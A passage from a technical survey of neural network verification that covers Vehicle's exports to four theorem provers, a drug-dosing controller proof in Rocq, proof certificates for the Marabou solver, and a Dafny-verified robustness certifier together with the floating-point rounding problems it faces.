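The Rocq export declares the network as an opaque parameter and uses the real numbers from the MathComp Analysis library. It normally writes the property as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Daggitt and colleagues list no link to the cache for Rocq, but Vehicle's documentation describes one. If the user supplies a cache, the export writes the property as a lemma instead, and a tactic called `vehicle_validate` compares the hashes and then accepts the stored result. The Imandra export also writes an opaque function and an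 axiom.

Isabelle users get a locale, which is a named set of assumptions:

```
locale WindCtrl =
  fixes controller
  assumes safe: "∀x. safeInput controller x ⟶
                     safeOutput controller x"
```

A theorem proved inside this locale has the form "for any controller that satisfies `safe`, the car stays on the road". This is the second part of the split, so Isabelle never has to accept an unproved claim about the network. However, the Isabelle export has no link to the cache, so users must check themselves that the file still matches the specification.

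An axiom and a locale behave differently when no function can satisfy the specification. Suppose a typo requires the output to be both above 1 and below 0 for every input. As an axiom in Rocq, this contradiction could be used to prove any theorem in the same project, whereas in Isabelle it affects only proofs inside the locale. Marabou would normally reject such a specification, but `vehicle export` also works without a cache and then turns every property into an unproved assumption.

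The car's axiom can't cause a contradiction, because Rocq has no other information about `controller` and the ideal controller satisfies the property. If the deployed network violates the property, the theorem is still logically valid but does not apply to that network.

### Booleans and propositions

Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans, which are true-or-false values that a program can compute, from propositions, which are statements that someone has to prove. A comparison such as x ≤ 0 can be written as either. A claim about all real numbers has to be a proposition because no program can check every real number, while the condition of an "if" has to be a Boolean because the program must choose a branch.

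Vehicle's language has only the type `Bool`, so the compiler must choose between the two in each place. An example from Daggitt and colleagues shows why it can't simply make one choice for each function. The function `neg` negates its argument, and the specification uses it in both ways:

| Vehicle | Agda |
|---|---|
| `neg b = not b` | `negBool b = not b` and `negProp b = ¬ b` |
| `calc x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1` | `calc x = if negBool (x ≤ᵇ 0) then 0 else 1` |
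| `safe = neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)` | `safe : negProp (∀ x . calc x ≤ f x)` |

The symbol ≤ᵇ is the version of "at most" that returns a Boolean. The negation in `calc` is part of a calculation, while the negation in `safe` applies to a statement about every real number.

Vehicle makes the choice by running its type checker again, as it does to trace quantifiers. It first replaces `Bool` and its operations with general versions that can be either Boolean or propositional. The definition of `neg` doesn't determine which version to use, so the checker makes the choice a hidden argument of the function. In `calc`, the "if" requires the Boolean version, and in `safe`, the quantifier requires the propositional one. A final step then writes a separate copy of `neg` for each version in use, and the specification writer doesn't see any of these steps.

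Daggitt and colleagues argue on paper that this pass preserves the meaning of every expression, provided that the type checker and the copying step are correct. The theorem covers the translation into an intermediate language shared by all four exports, but not the code that turns this language into text for each prover. A mistake in that code could make a prover assume something that Marabou never checked.

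Imandra needs no such distinction because all its propositions are Boolean functions that it can run.

### Tensor sizes without dependent types

Isabelle has no dependent types, so its tensor type can't include a size. Adding two tensors of different sizes therefore type-checks, and the result is `undefined`, a fixed value that users can prove almost nothing about. Vehicle has already checked the sizes in the specification, so the exported assumptions never add mismatched tensors.

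The network itself needs more care. If its output were just "a tensor", Isabelle could not rule out an empty one, and a proof that reads the first entry would get stuck. Vehicle therefore defines a new Isabelle type for each size:

```
typedef InputTensor = "{a :: R tensor. dims a = [2]}"
```

This is the set of real tensors whose list of dimensions is [2]. Isabelle types cannot be empty, so Vehicle also generates a proof that the set has at least one member.

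Values of the new type still have to work with Isabelle's ordinary tensor functions. Isabelle can insert conversions automatically, but not in both directions between the same two types. Vehicle's library works around this limit with a third type, `FlexTensor`. Every library function takes ordinary tensors and returns a `FlexTensor`, which Isabelle then converts to whatever type the next function requires.

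The Rocq team built a tensor library on top of existing matrices. In the form that Vehicle uses, a 28-by-28 image becomes a matrix with one row and 784 columns, so theorems about adding matrices carry over to tensors with little extra work. The library has since become part of MathComp. Imandra's new library stores a tensor as a record with a list of dimensions and a list of entries, and separate conditions require the two lists to be consistent.

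Daggitt and colleagues report how much code each export took:

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent types | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tensor library already available | no | no | yes | no |
| Lines of library code in the prover | 396 | 794 | 178 | 1,739 |
| Lines of Haskell in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |

Isabelle needed the smallest library because it already had tensors, but it needed the most code in Vehicle's compiler. The two rows add up to 1,159 lines for Isabelle and 1,168 for Agda, so the existing tensor library saved less work than one would guess from the 178 lines. All four totals are small compared with Vehicle's code for training and solvers, which is 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python.

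The team proved the car theorem in all four provers. The proof uses only addition, multiplication by constants and induction, so it is an easy test of the provers.

### A drug-dosing controller

The second case study has continuous dynamics and was carried out only in Rocq. A network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic, based on the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, C_safe, however many doses are given.

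The model treats the body as a single container of blood with volume V. A dose D enters the blood at a rate set by kₐ and leaves it at a rate set by kₑ, so its concentration after time t is

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

This rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all doses so far.

To find ψ, Daggitt and colleagues assume that the time between doses is at least the time a dose takes to peak. Every earlier dose is then past its peak when the next one is given. They require of the network that

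current concentration + peak concentration of the new dose ≤ C_safe

whenever the current concentration is between 0 and C_safe and the other inputs are in their normal ranges, such as 36.5 to 40 for temperature and 18 to 89 for age.

The Rocq proof is by induction on the number of doses. Before the newest dose, the total is safe by the induction hypothesis. Afterwards, the concentration from earlier doses can only fall, so it never exceeds its value at the time of the new dose. The new dose never contributes more than its peak. By ψ, the sum of that earlier value and the peak is at most C_safe.

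Marabou can't handle exponentials or logarithms, but it doesn't need to. Once kₐ and kₑ have fixed values, the peak is a constant multiple of the dose, so the condition on the network is linear in the dose. The example command in the paper sets kₐ to 3.5 and kₑ to 4.5. The peak then comes at about t = 0.25, where the two exponentials are roughly 0.3227 and 0.4149, and its height is about 0.323 D/V.

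Those decimals are rounded, so the specification uses a lower and an upper bound for each exponential, chosen to overestimate the peak. With 0.322 and 0.415, for example, the multiple becomes 3.5 × (0.415 − 0.322) = 0.3255. Marabou then searches through the network's cases to prove a slightly stricter condition than necessary, and Rocq proves that the true exponentials lie within the bounds.

The network has 5 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and 1 output, for a total of 9,089 constants. The team trained it with a loss function that Vehicle generated from the specification, and Marabou then verified it. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses around 200 items from existing libraries. It also required a new result about the derivative of a maximum of two functions, which is now part of MathComp Analysis. The proof needs this result because a dose contributes nothing before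 the patient receives it, so the model takes the maximum of 0 and the formula above. To the team's knowledge, the Rocq proof is the first of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover.

The exported file differs from the printed specification because Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities. The exported file treats concentrations from 99% of C_safe upwards separately, requiring the dose there to be below a small constant. It also requires the dose to be greater than zero at every concentration. At exactly C_safe, any positive dose pushes the total above the limit, so the exported properties do not imply the printed condition by themselves. The proof needs another step there, such as treating very small doses as zero.

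The theorem rules out only an overdose. A network that hardly ever gave antibiotics would also satisfy ψ. The team trained this network on simulated data and built it to show that some network can meet the specification.

The Rocq proof covers any distinct positive values of kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou's answer covers only the values the user supplied. The user has to run the solver again for a patient who absorbs the drug at a different rate, and the guarantee assumes that kₐ and kₑ are known exactly.

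Daggitt and colleagues also consider whether the proof could be repeated in other provers. Isabelle already has most of the mathematics, Agda has none of the libraries the proof relies on, and Imandra would need exponentials, logarithms, limits and derivatives. Vehicle gives users a choice of prover for the network's specification, but only one or two may have the mathematics needed to model the system's physics.

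### Whether the compiler belongs inside the prover

An obvious alternative is to build Vehicle's language inside a theorem prover. The network, its specification and the proof about the system would then share one logic, and nobody would need to trust a translation between them. Daggitt and colleagues give six reasons against this:

| Reason | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Trained networks have too many operators and weights for a prover | the network |
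| Training needs machine-learning libraries that no prover they know of supports | the network |
| Finished networks often have to run on custom chips, which provers don't support | the network |
| Generating queries for large inputs is slow | the compiler |
| A compiler built into one prover is no use to people who work in another | the compiler |
| Machine-learning practitioners are unlikely to work in a prover | the compiler |

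The second column, which is not theirs, matters for judging the argument. The reasons that concern the network are good grounds for keeping it in an ONNX file, although TorchLean has weakened those about representation and training. They do not determine where the compiler should be. A compiler written in Agda could leave the ONNX file alone and generate queries for Marabou and a loss function for PyTorch, as Vehicle does. Amethyst already sends queries from Agda to separate solvers.

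How much compilation speed matters depends on the application. Vehicle compiled the ACAS Xu properties in under half a second, so a compiler 100 times slower would still finish within a minute. Slow compilation would be a serious problem for networks that take camera images as input, but neither case study includes such a network.

Reuse is the most convincing reason. Connecting each prover took between 1,159 and 2,601 lines of new code, compared with about 64,000 for the tool itself. The team also benefited from reuse when they moved the dosing proof from Agda to Rocq without changing the specification language. They had started with Agda because they knew it well, but it lacked libraries for real numbers, tensors and differential equations. If they had built the compiler in Agda, they would have had to write those libraries or start again.

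The claim about practitioners is plausible, but Daggitt and colleagues present it as a belief and give no evidence from users. Vehicle offers practitioners a Python interface instead.

One of the two drawbacks the team admits is that a specification might mean something different in Vehicle and in the prover. They consider this unlikely because Vehicle's language is small and the export pass simplifies it further. A user can also compare the exported file, which is about a page long for the car, with the specification. This can catch a wrong export but not a wrong query. The prover assumes the property in the exported file, but Marabou checks the one in the query, and many queries are too long to read. A compiler inside the prover could come with a machine-checked proof that the two properties agree. The existing Agda proofs about Vehicle's translation cover only a model of the compiler.

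The other drawback is that the prover can't examine or run the network, so users can't apply results such as the monotonicity and Lipschitz theorems to it. Daggitt and colleagues suggest that users could divide a network with meaningful internal parts into several networks, each with its own specification. The prover also has only the properties in the specification, so if a proof later needs another fact, such as that the controller barely steers when the car is near the centre, the user has to add it to the specification, run Marabou again and export a new file.

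Marabou's "unsat" answer is the largest item in the trusted base, and building the compiler into the prover would not remove it. Daggitt and colleagues expect proof certificates to change this, and the Isabelle export is already in a suitable form for them. If a user supplies a definition of the network and a checked proof that it satisfies the locale's assumption, Isabelle can turn every theorem in the locale into a theorem about that network without reproving it.

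## Proof certificates: checking the solver's answer inside a prover

All four of Vehicle's exports assume that Marabou's "unsat" answer is correct. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers verifying Marabou itself close to infeasible because the library is so complex. It is easier to have the solver produce a proof certificate, a record of why no counterexample exists, and check it with a much simpler program. If the check succeeds, bugs in the solver's search no longer matter.

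Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced certificates for "unsat" answers.

### Contradictions by addition

Suppose a solver has to satisfy x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0. The second constraint is the same as −x ≥ 0, and adding this to x ≥ 1 gives 0 ≥ 1. That is false, so no x satisfies both.

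Sometimes the constraints must be multiplied by constants before adding them gives a contradiction. For example, 2x + y ≥ 4, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 cannot all hold, because doubling the second constraint and adding the third gives 2x + y ≤ 3. The certificate lists the multipliers for the three constraints in order, which are 1, 2 and 1. Finding the multipliers can take a solver many steps, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions.

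Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear constraints has no solution. The multipliers for inequalities must be at least zero, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, but equations can have any multiplier.

Marabou represents the linear parts of a network as equations A·V = 0, where V lists all the variables, and gives each variable a lower and an upper bound. Its certificate is a vector w with one multiplier for each equation. The checker adds the multiplied equations into one and uses the bounds to find the largest value its left side can take. If that value is negative, the left side cannot equal 0, so the constraints have no solution. The simplex method combines equations in this way during its search, so Marabou can record the multipliers as it runs.

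### A tree of cases

Farkas' lemma applies only to linear constraints, so the certificate must also record how Marabou split ReLUs into their two phases. The certificate is a tree that follows the solver's search, with a split at each branching point and a contradiction at each leaf.

Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two ReLUs in a row:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
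y = f₂

The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Two splits give three leaves:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | not split | b₁ = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, but an inactive ReLU needs b₁ ≤ 0 |
| active | inactive | f₂ = 0, but f₂ = y ≥ 0.25 |
| active | active | b₂ = −2(x₁ − x₂) ≤ −2, but an active ReLU needs b₂ ≥ 0 |

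The leaf with the first ReLU inactive is the same contradiction as x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0. When both ReLUs are active, the certificate multiplies three equations:

−2 · (x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0)
1 · (−b₂ − 2f₁ = 0)
−2 · (b₁ − f₁ = 0)

Their sum is −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. The left side cannot equal 0 because its largest value is −2, reached when x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and b₂ = 0.

This proof is longer than necessary. The bounds alone show that b₁ is at least 1, so the first ReLU is always active, the second is always inactive, and y is always 0. A solver that used these facts would need no splits, so proof length depends on the solver's search as well as the network.

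Marabou may tighten the bounds on its variables thousands of times in one run. Storing a proof of every new bound would take a lot of memory, and many bounds never contribute to a contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps only two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Whenever a bound improves, Marabou updates its vector so that the new bound follows directly from the vector and the bounds at the start of the current case.

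Some new bounds follow from the ReLU function rather than from a linear equation. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f ≤ 5, then b ≤ 5. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma, with a vector that proves f ≤ 5 and the name of the rule it used. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

A program checks a certificate by walking through the tree. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query. It also checks the lemmas and does the addition at every leaf. It doesn't search, run the simplex method or divide, so it is much simpler than Marabou.

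### What the proofs cost

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "unsat" for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 12,900 per proof.

The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 queries, probably because of rounding errors. Isac and colleagues sent these leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which uses more reliable arithmetic. cvc5 proved each leaf contradictory in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers to these queries were correct, although parts of its proofs were not. The experiment also suggests that general SMT solvers, though poor at verifying whole networks, could be useful for solving the much smaller problem at a single leaf.

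Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Checking them usually took less time than solving the queries. The true overhead may be higher, because Isac and colleagues had to turn off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which could not yet produce proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production still supported only some of the solver's features. In the 2022 experiment, Marabou simplified each query before it began recording the proof, so the certificates do not cover mistakes in that step.

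A certificate can be far larger than the network. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, which gives at least 305 equations before simplification. If each of 12,900 leaves stored a full vector, with one number per equation, the certificate would contain about 3.9 million numbers, roughly 300 times as many as the network's 13,000 constants. The estimate is rough because some leaves only name a variable with contradictory bounds, while lemmas add more vectors.

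The number of splits, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the size of the network. There may be no method that produces a short certificate for every "unsat" answer. Isac and colleagues point out that such a method would prove that NP equals coNP, and so settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

### A checker written in Imandra

The original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors of its own. For example, if the largest possible value of the left side is exactly 0, the constraints may have a solution, but the checker will report a contradiction if it computes that value as −0.0000000001.

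*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a new checker written in Imandra, the theorem prover behind CheckINN. Imandra computes with exact numbers, so the checker doesn't round. Imandra definitions are also executable programs, so the researchers reasoned about the same code that runs.

They proved that if the checker accepts a leaf, the linear constraints at that leaf have no solution. With every term moved to one side, each equation has the form p = 0 and each inequality the form q ≥ 0. At any solution, the multiplied equations would add up to 0 and the multiplied inequalities to at least 0, so their total could not be negative. The checker accepts a leaf only if the total is a negative constant, so no solution can exist.

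This is only one direction of Farkas' lemma. The other direction, that every contradictory set of linear constraints has a certificate, determines whether the solver can always find one. It doesn't affect whether an accepted certificate is valid, so Desmartin and colleagues did not need to prove it in Imandra.

They also proved that when the checker splits a ReLU in the tree, every solution belongs to at least one of the two branches, and that each of the eight rules for ReLU lemmas is correct. Imandra proved all eight rules automatically.

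Marabou's vectors must be converted into the form that the Imandra theorem uses. Desmartin and colleagues proved on paper that the conversion always works. A mistake in the conversion could make the checker reject a good proof but not accept a bad leaf, because the checker tests the converted certificate.

The 2024 paper leaves to future work the important theorem that if the checker accepts a whole tree, the query has no solution. The separate results about leaves, splits and lemmas are the main parts of the proof, but someone still has to combine them and prove that the program applies them correctly throughout the tree. Komendantskaya calls the checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Desmartin and colleagues more accurately claim only a "certified core".

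The C++ checker and the Imandra checker both accepted every proof from 90 "unsat" queries about a network that steers a small robot. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,100 times as long. Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve a query and produce its proof. If that figure is also an average, checking a proof in Imandra took over 100 times as long as finding it.

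Exact arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues believe that much of it comes from data structures they chose to make proofs easier, and that faster ones would help. The tested proofs came from queries that Marabou could solve in about a second, so the test gives little reason to expect the 2024 checker to handle the much larger ACAS Xu proofs in reasonable time.

### From a checked proof to a theorem

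Even a fully verified checker would prove only that a list of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints has no solution. But the theorem required for the car or the drug-dosing system is about a function called `controller`. Connecting the two requires a definition of that function in the prover, a proof that the equations describe it, and a proof that the bounds express the negation of the specification.

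Vehicle's exports leave `controller` undefined, so a certificate cannot prove anything about it. The weights therefore have to go back into the prover, which Vehicle was designed to avoid. This seems manageable for the dosing controller, which has 9,089 constants, but would be much harder for an image classifier with millions.

Checking a certificate would be easier than what Imandra did in CheckINN, where it had to search for a proof itself and succeeded only with pruned networks. With a certificate, the search is already done, so the prover only has to do arithmetic. But there may be a lot of arithmetic, and the Imandra timings show how slow it can be.

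### Proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code

Komendantskaya proposes a name for programs in which all these proofs fit together. In proof-carrying code, a term that Necula coined in the 1990s, a program comes with a proof of its own safety. "Proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code" extends this to programs that combine ordinary code with a neural network. The proof consists of three lemmas:

1. Ξ(f)
2. for every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
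3. for every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))

The second lemma closes the embedding gap between Ξ, which concerns the network f alone, and Φ, which is stated in meaningful units. The third adds the surrounding program s and its safety property Ψ. A certificate would prove Ξ(f).

Her example is a car following another car that travels at constant speed. If the follower can brake at a rate B and is closing the gap at speed v, it needs v²/(2B) of distance to match the other car's speed. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, this is 40 metres. The network must brake at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is larger than that distance. This requirement imitates a simple controller that always brakes, so it tests the proof method and is not a realistic way to drive.

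The example is already too hard for Vehicle and Marabou, because v² is non-linear. Farkas' lemma does not cover such constraints either. Someone would have to replace the curve with straight lines, or use a solver for polynomial constraints and develop a different kind of certificate for it.

Komendantskaya also asked for links to provers other than Agda, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* has since added three. She wants languages such as Vehicle to include certificate checking, and more solvers to have certified checkers. Some newer solvers give probabilistic guarantees, and checking their certificates would require a prover with a good probability theory library, such as Rocq with Mathematical Components.

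There is also no machine-checked proof that the loss function used in training matches the specification. Researchers have formalised quantifier-free logics for loss functions, but most useful specifications begin with "for every x". A recent proposal treats quantifiers as a kind of average over a probability space. Proving its properties in Rocq would require integrals and several inequalities that the existing libraries do not yet fully support. This work could make training more reliable, but the safety proof does not depend on it. If the loss function is wrong, the trained network may violate the specification, and the solver will then find a counterexample or fail to produce a certificate.

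### Smaller proofs and other verifiers

Two 2025 papers build on Marabou's proof trees. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* aims to make the proofs smaller.

Certificates may also speed up the search. The multipliers at a leaf identify the constraints that caused the contradiction. In the example with two ReLUs, they show that the two ReLUs cannot both be active. If the network had ten more ReLUs, the solver could record this fact and skip that combination whatever the phases of the other ten. SAT and SMT solvers rely heavily on this technique, called clause learning. Isac and colleagues suggested it for network verifiers in 2022, and *PICID* (2025) develops a proof-driven version.

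Verifiers based on bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, need a different kind of certificate. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and the query that asks whether y can reach 1.5. Over this range, two straight lines lie on or above the two ReLUs:

ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½
ReLU(−x) ≤ −½x + ½

Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1, so the answer is "unsat", and the lines are the certificate. A checker only has to test each line at x = −1 and x = 1, regardless of how the solver found it. This is enough because a ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so a line that is on or above the graph at both ends is also on or above it in between.

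TorchLean checks certificates of this kind in Lean. George and colleagues treat the external solver as an untrusted source of bounds, and Lean recalculates those bounds on its own graph of the network. For harder problems, α,β-CROWN also splits ReLUs into cases, so a complete certificate would need the tree of cases as well as the bounding lines.

The field's main competition still gives developers little reason to make their tools produce proofs. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, but it doesn't need a certificate to earn the points for "unsat".

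### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate covers the solver's search, which is only one step between the specification and the deployed program:

| Step | Possible mistake | Would the certificate reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the specification into a query | Joining two conditions with "and" instead of "or" | no |
| Turning the ONNX file into equations | Swapping two weights | no |
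| Searching for a counterexample | Missing a case | yes |
| Deploying the network | Running a different version | no |

The car specification shows that a wrong query can have a valid proof. If someone joins its two output conditions with "and", the certificate only has to add them to get the contradiction 0 ≥ 2.5. It uses none of the network's equations, which hints at the mistake. A tool could warn users about such proofs, although a certificate that does use the weights may still be for the wrong query.

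The Imandra checker receives the equations from Marabou along with the proof, so it can't check whether the equations match the ONNX file. Proving that they match would require a formal definition of the ONNX operators, which does not yet exist.

The ONNX file may also differ from the trained network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers prove properties of the ONNX translation, not the original. Some export tools run the network once and record the operations it performs, so if the network's code contains an "if", the file may include only the branch taken in that run. George and colleagues add that an exported network can have the right tensor shapes but use the wrong padding or attention mask. A certificate for such a network would be valid, but for a different computation from the trained network's. Vehicle's hash can show that the ONNX file has not changed since verification,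 but not that the file matched the trained network or that the deployed program uses it.

The certificate and the program may also differ in their arithmetic, because the certificate concerns real numbers and the program rounds. Rounding affects counterexamples too. In VNN-COMP 2026, the judges ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the judges did not use that result to penalise tools that had answered "unsat". Two tools could therefore give opposite answers to the same query and both receive full points.

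## A robustness certifier proved correct in Dafny, and the floating-point gap

The Imandra checker has to examine a new certificate for every "unsat" answer. An alternative is to write a small program that certifies robustness and prove once that it never certifies an input wrongly. The program can then be run on any network of the supported kind without a new proof. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe such a program in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language in which functions have preconditions, which callers must establish, and postconditions, which the function must guarantee. Dafny checks these conditions with an SMT solver before the program runs.

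### The margin test

Tobler and colleagues place a Lipschitz bound, a limit on a function's rate of change, on the margin, which is the winning class's lead over another class. Suppose that a network N gives class j the highest score at the input x. Its margin over class i is

m = N(x)ⱼ − N(x)ᵢ

If L is a Lipschitz bound on this margin, moving the input by a distance of at most ε changes m by at most Lε. Class i therefore cannot overtake class j as long as

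m > L · ε

The program certifies x only if this holds for every other class. With L = 4 and ε = 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 0.4. A margin of 0.5 passes, because at least 0.1 remains. A margin of 0.3 fails, but the input may still be robust. For example, if the margin actually changes at a rate of at most 2 near x, it can fall by only 0.2.

The bound L is calculated from the weights. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the norm of a layer's matrix bounds the whole layer. The layer bounds are multiplied, as in Brucker and Stell's Isabelle library, which avoids splitting ReLUs but can make L larger than necessary. In the last layer, the margin depends on the difference between two rows of weights, so the length of that difference is used as the layer's bound. If the earlier layers have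 bounds of 2 and 0.8 and the difference is (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, then L = 2 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 4.

### What Dafny proves

The certifying function receives the network's output v′, the radius ε and a table of margin bounds. Its postcondition is that if it returns "true", then:

for every network N and input v, if N(v) = v′ and the table is valid for N, every input within ε of v gets the same label as v

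The statement covers every network of the supported kind, so the proof contains no weights. Another function computes the table, and its postcondition guarantees that the bounds are valid. The function starts at the last layer and multiplies in one earlier layer at a time. Dafny checks that the product after each step is a valid bound for the part of the network covered so far.

The hardest part is computing the operator norms, which a program can only approximate. Klas Leino and colleagues, who invented the training method behind this work, approximated them with the power method, which approaches each norm from below. An estimate slightly too low can make the certifier accept an input that is not robust.

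Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the operator norm and brings the two norms closer together. Take the matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose operator norm is 4:

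| Multiplications | Diagonal | Frobenius norm | Bound after taking roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 9, 16 | 18.36 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 81, 256 | 268.51 | 4.05 |

The program computes with exact fractions. To keep them short, it cuts entries to 16 decimal places after each multiplication and adds a bound on the resulting error. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The trusted base also includes Dafny, its solver and its compiler.

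Tobler and colleagues found three errors in the unverified program by Leino and colleagues, which shows why a proof is useful even for such a short calculation. One error came from a small constant meant to prevent division by zero, which made the norms too low for layers with small weights. On a network they had rescaled to trigger this error, the program reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly labelled and robust at ε = 1.58, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another error made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal, although the margin there is zero. In the third, rounding turned the bounds for tiny weights into 0.

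### How much it certifies

Tobler and colleagues tested the Dafny program on three image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each:

| Dataset | Hidden nodes | Accuracy | ε | Time to compute bounds | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
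| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

The program computes the bounds once per network, and each answer then takes about 8 milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network has about 1.8 million weights, judging by its layer sizes, compared with about 7,000 in StarChild's example. A program verified in its host language can therefore handle large networks if the proof covers the program rather than each network.

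On each network, the safer calculation certified a share within 0.3 percentage points of the unverified program's figure. On MNIST, attacks on the same images showed that at most 97.46% could be robust, only 1.72 points above the certified share.

These radii are Euclidean distances. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.3 evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each pixel changes by about 0.011, or less than three of its 255 brightness steps. A Euclidean radius of 0.3 is therefore much less demanding than a radius of 0.3 applied to each pixel separately.

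The method covers only robustness. The car's steering condition and ACAS Xu property 3 would each need a different test and a new proof. The method also supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, though Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add. All three networks were trained with Leino and colleagues' method, which keeps the Lipschitz bounds small, so the results aren't evidence that the test would certify much on an ordinary network.

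Murray (2026), one of the certifier's developers, later attacked the same CIFAR-10 network in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* and found that at least 33.4% of the test images were not robust. The certifier accepts 46.1%, so the remaining 20.5% are neither certified nor shown to be non-robust. Murray takes this gap as a sign that the certifier's bound is loose for this network.

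### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The Dafny theorem is about networks that compute with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits and round after each operation. A 32-bit number has 24 such digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. As a result,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

The order of additions therefore matters, and it varies between processors and software libraries. The same ONNX file can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

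Rounding can affect both the certifier's arithmetic and the network's. Exact fractions prevent rounding errors only in the certifier, and Tobler and colleagues list the network's rounding as an open problem.

Researchers already knew that this could invalidate a verification result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a verifier based on mathematical optimisation, on two small image classifiers. They looked for images that MIPVerify only just accepted as robust, then ran the networks with five implementations of convolution. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out.

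Jia and Rinard warned against verifying a slightly larger radius than needed, because nobody has proved that the extra distance covers the rounding error. An exact solver would not be enough either, since its answer would apply only to a network that also computed exactly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, later proved that correct bounds on the real-valued network need not hold for the deployed one. Every verifier they tested failed in at least some of their cases.

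A Lipschitz certifier seems less vulnerable to rounding errors than MIPVerify, because its loose bounds might absorb them. Murray tested this on the three networks from the Dafny study. He found certified inputs with a differently labelled neighbour, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found none at the standard radii with ordinary 8-bit images.

Murray then altered the networks so that large constants cancelled in real arithmetic but left rounding errors in floating point. The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the real-number test certified 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of these, he found an image within the standard radius that the network labelled differently when run. There were 204 such cases for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. The search could miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

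The search therefore found no sign that rounding was a practical problem for the original networks on ordinary images. But the certifier can't distinguish these networks from the altered ones, because it never checks the size of the rounding errors. This matters most when someone certifies a network from an untrusted source.

### The corrected test

Rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network is not a Lipschitz function and a larger L would not solve the problem. Murray instead keeps the bound for the real-valued network and adds a separate allowance for rounding.

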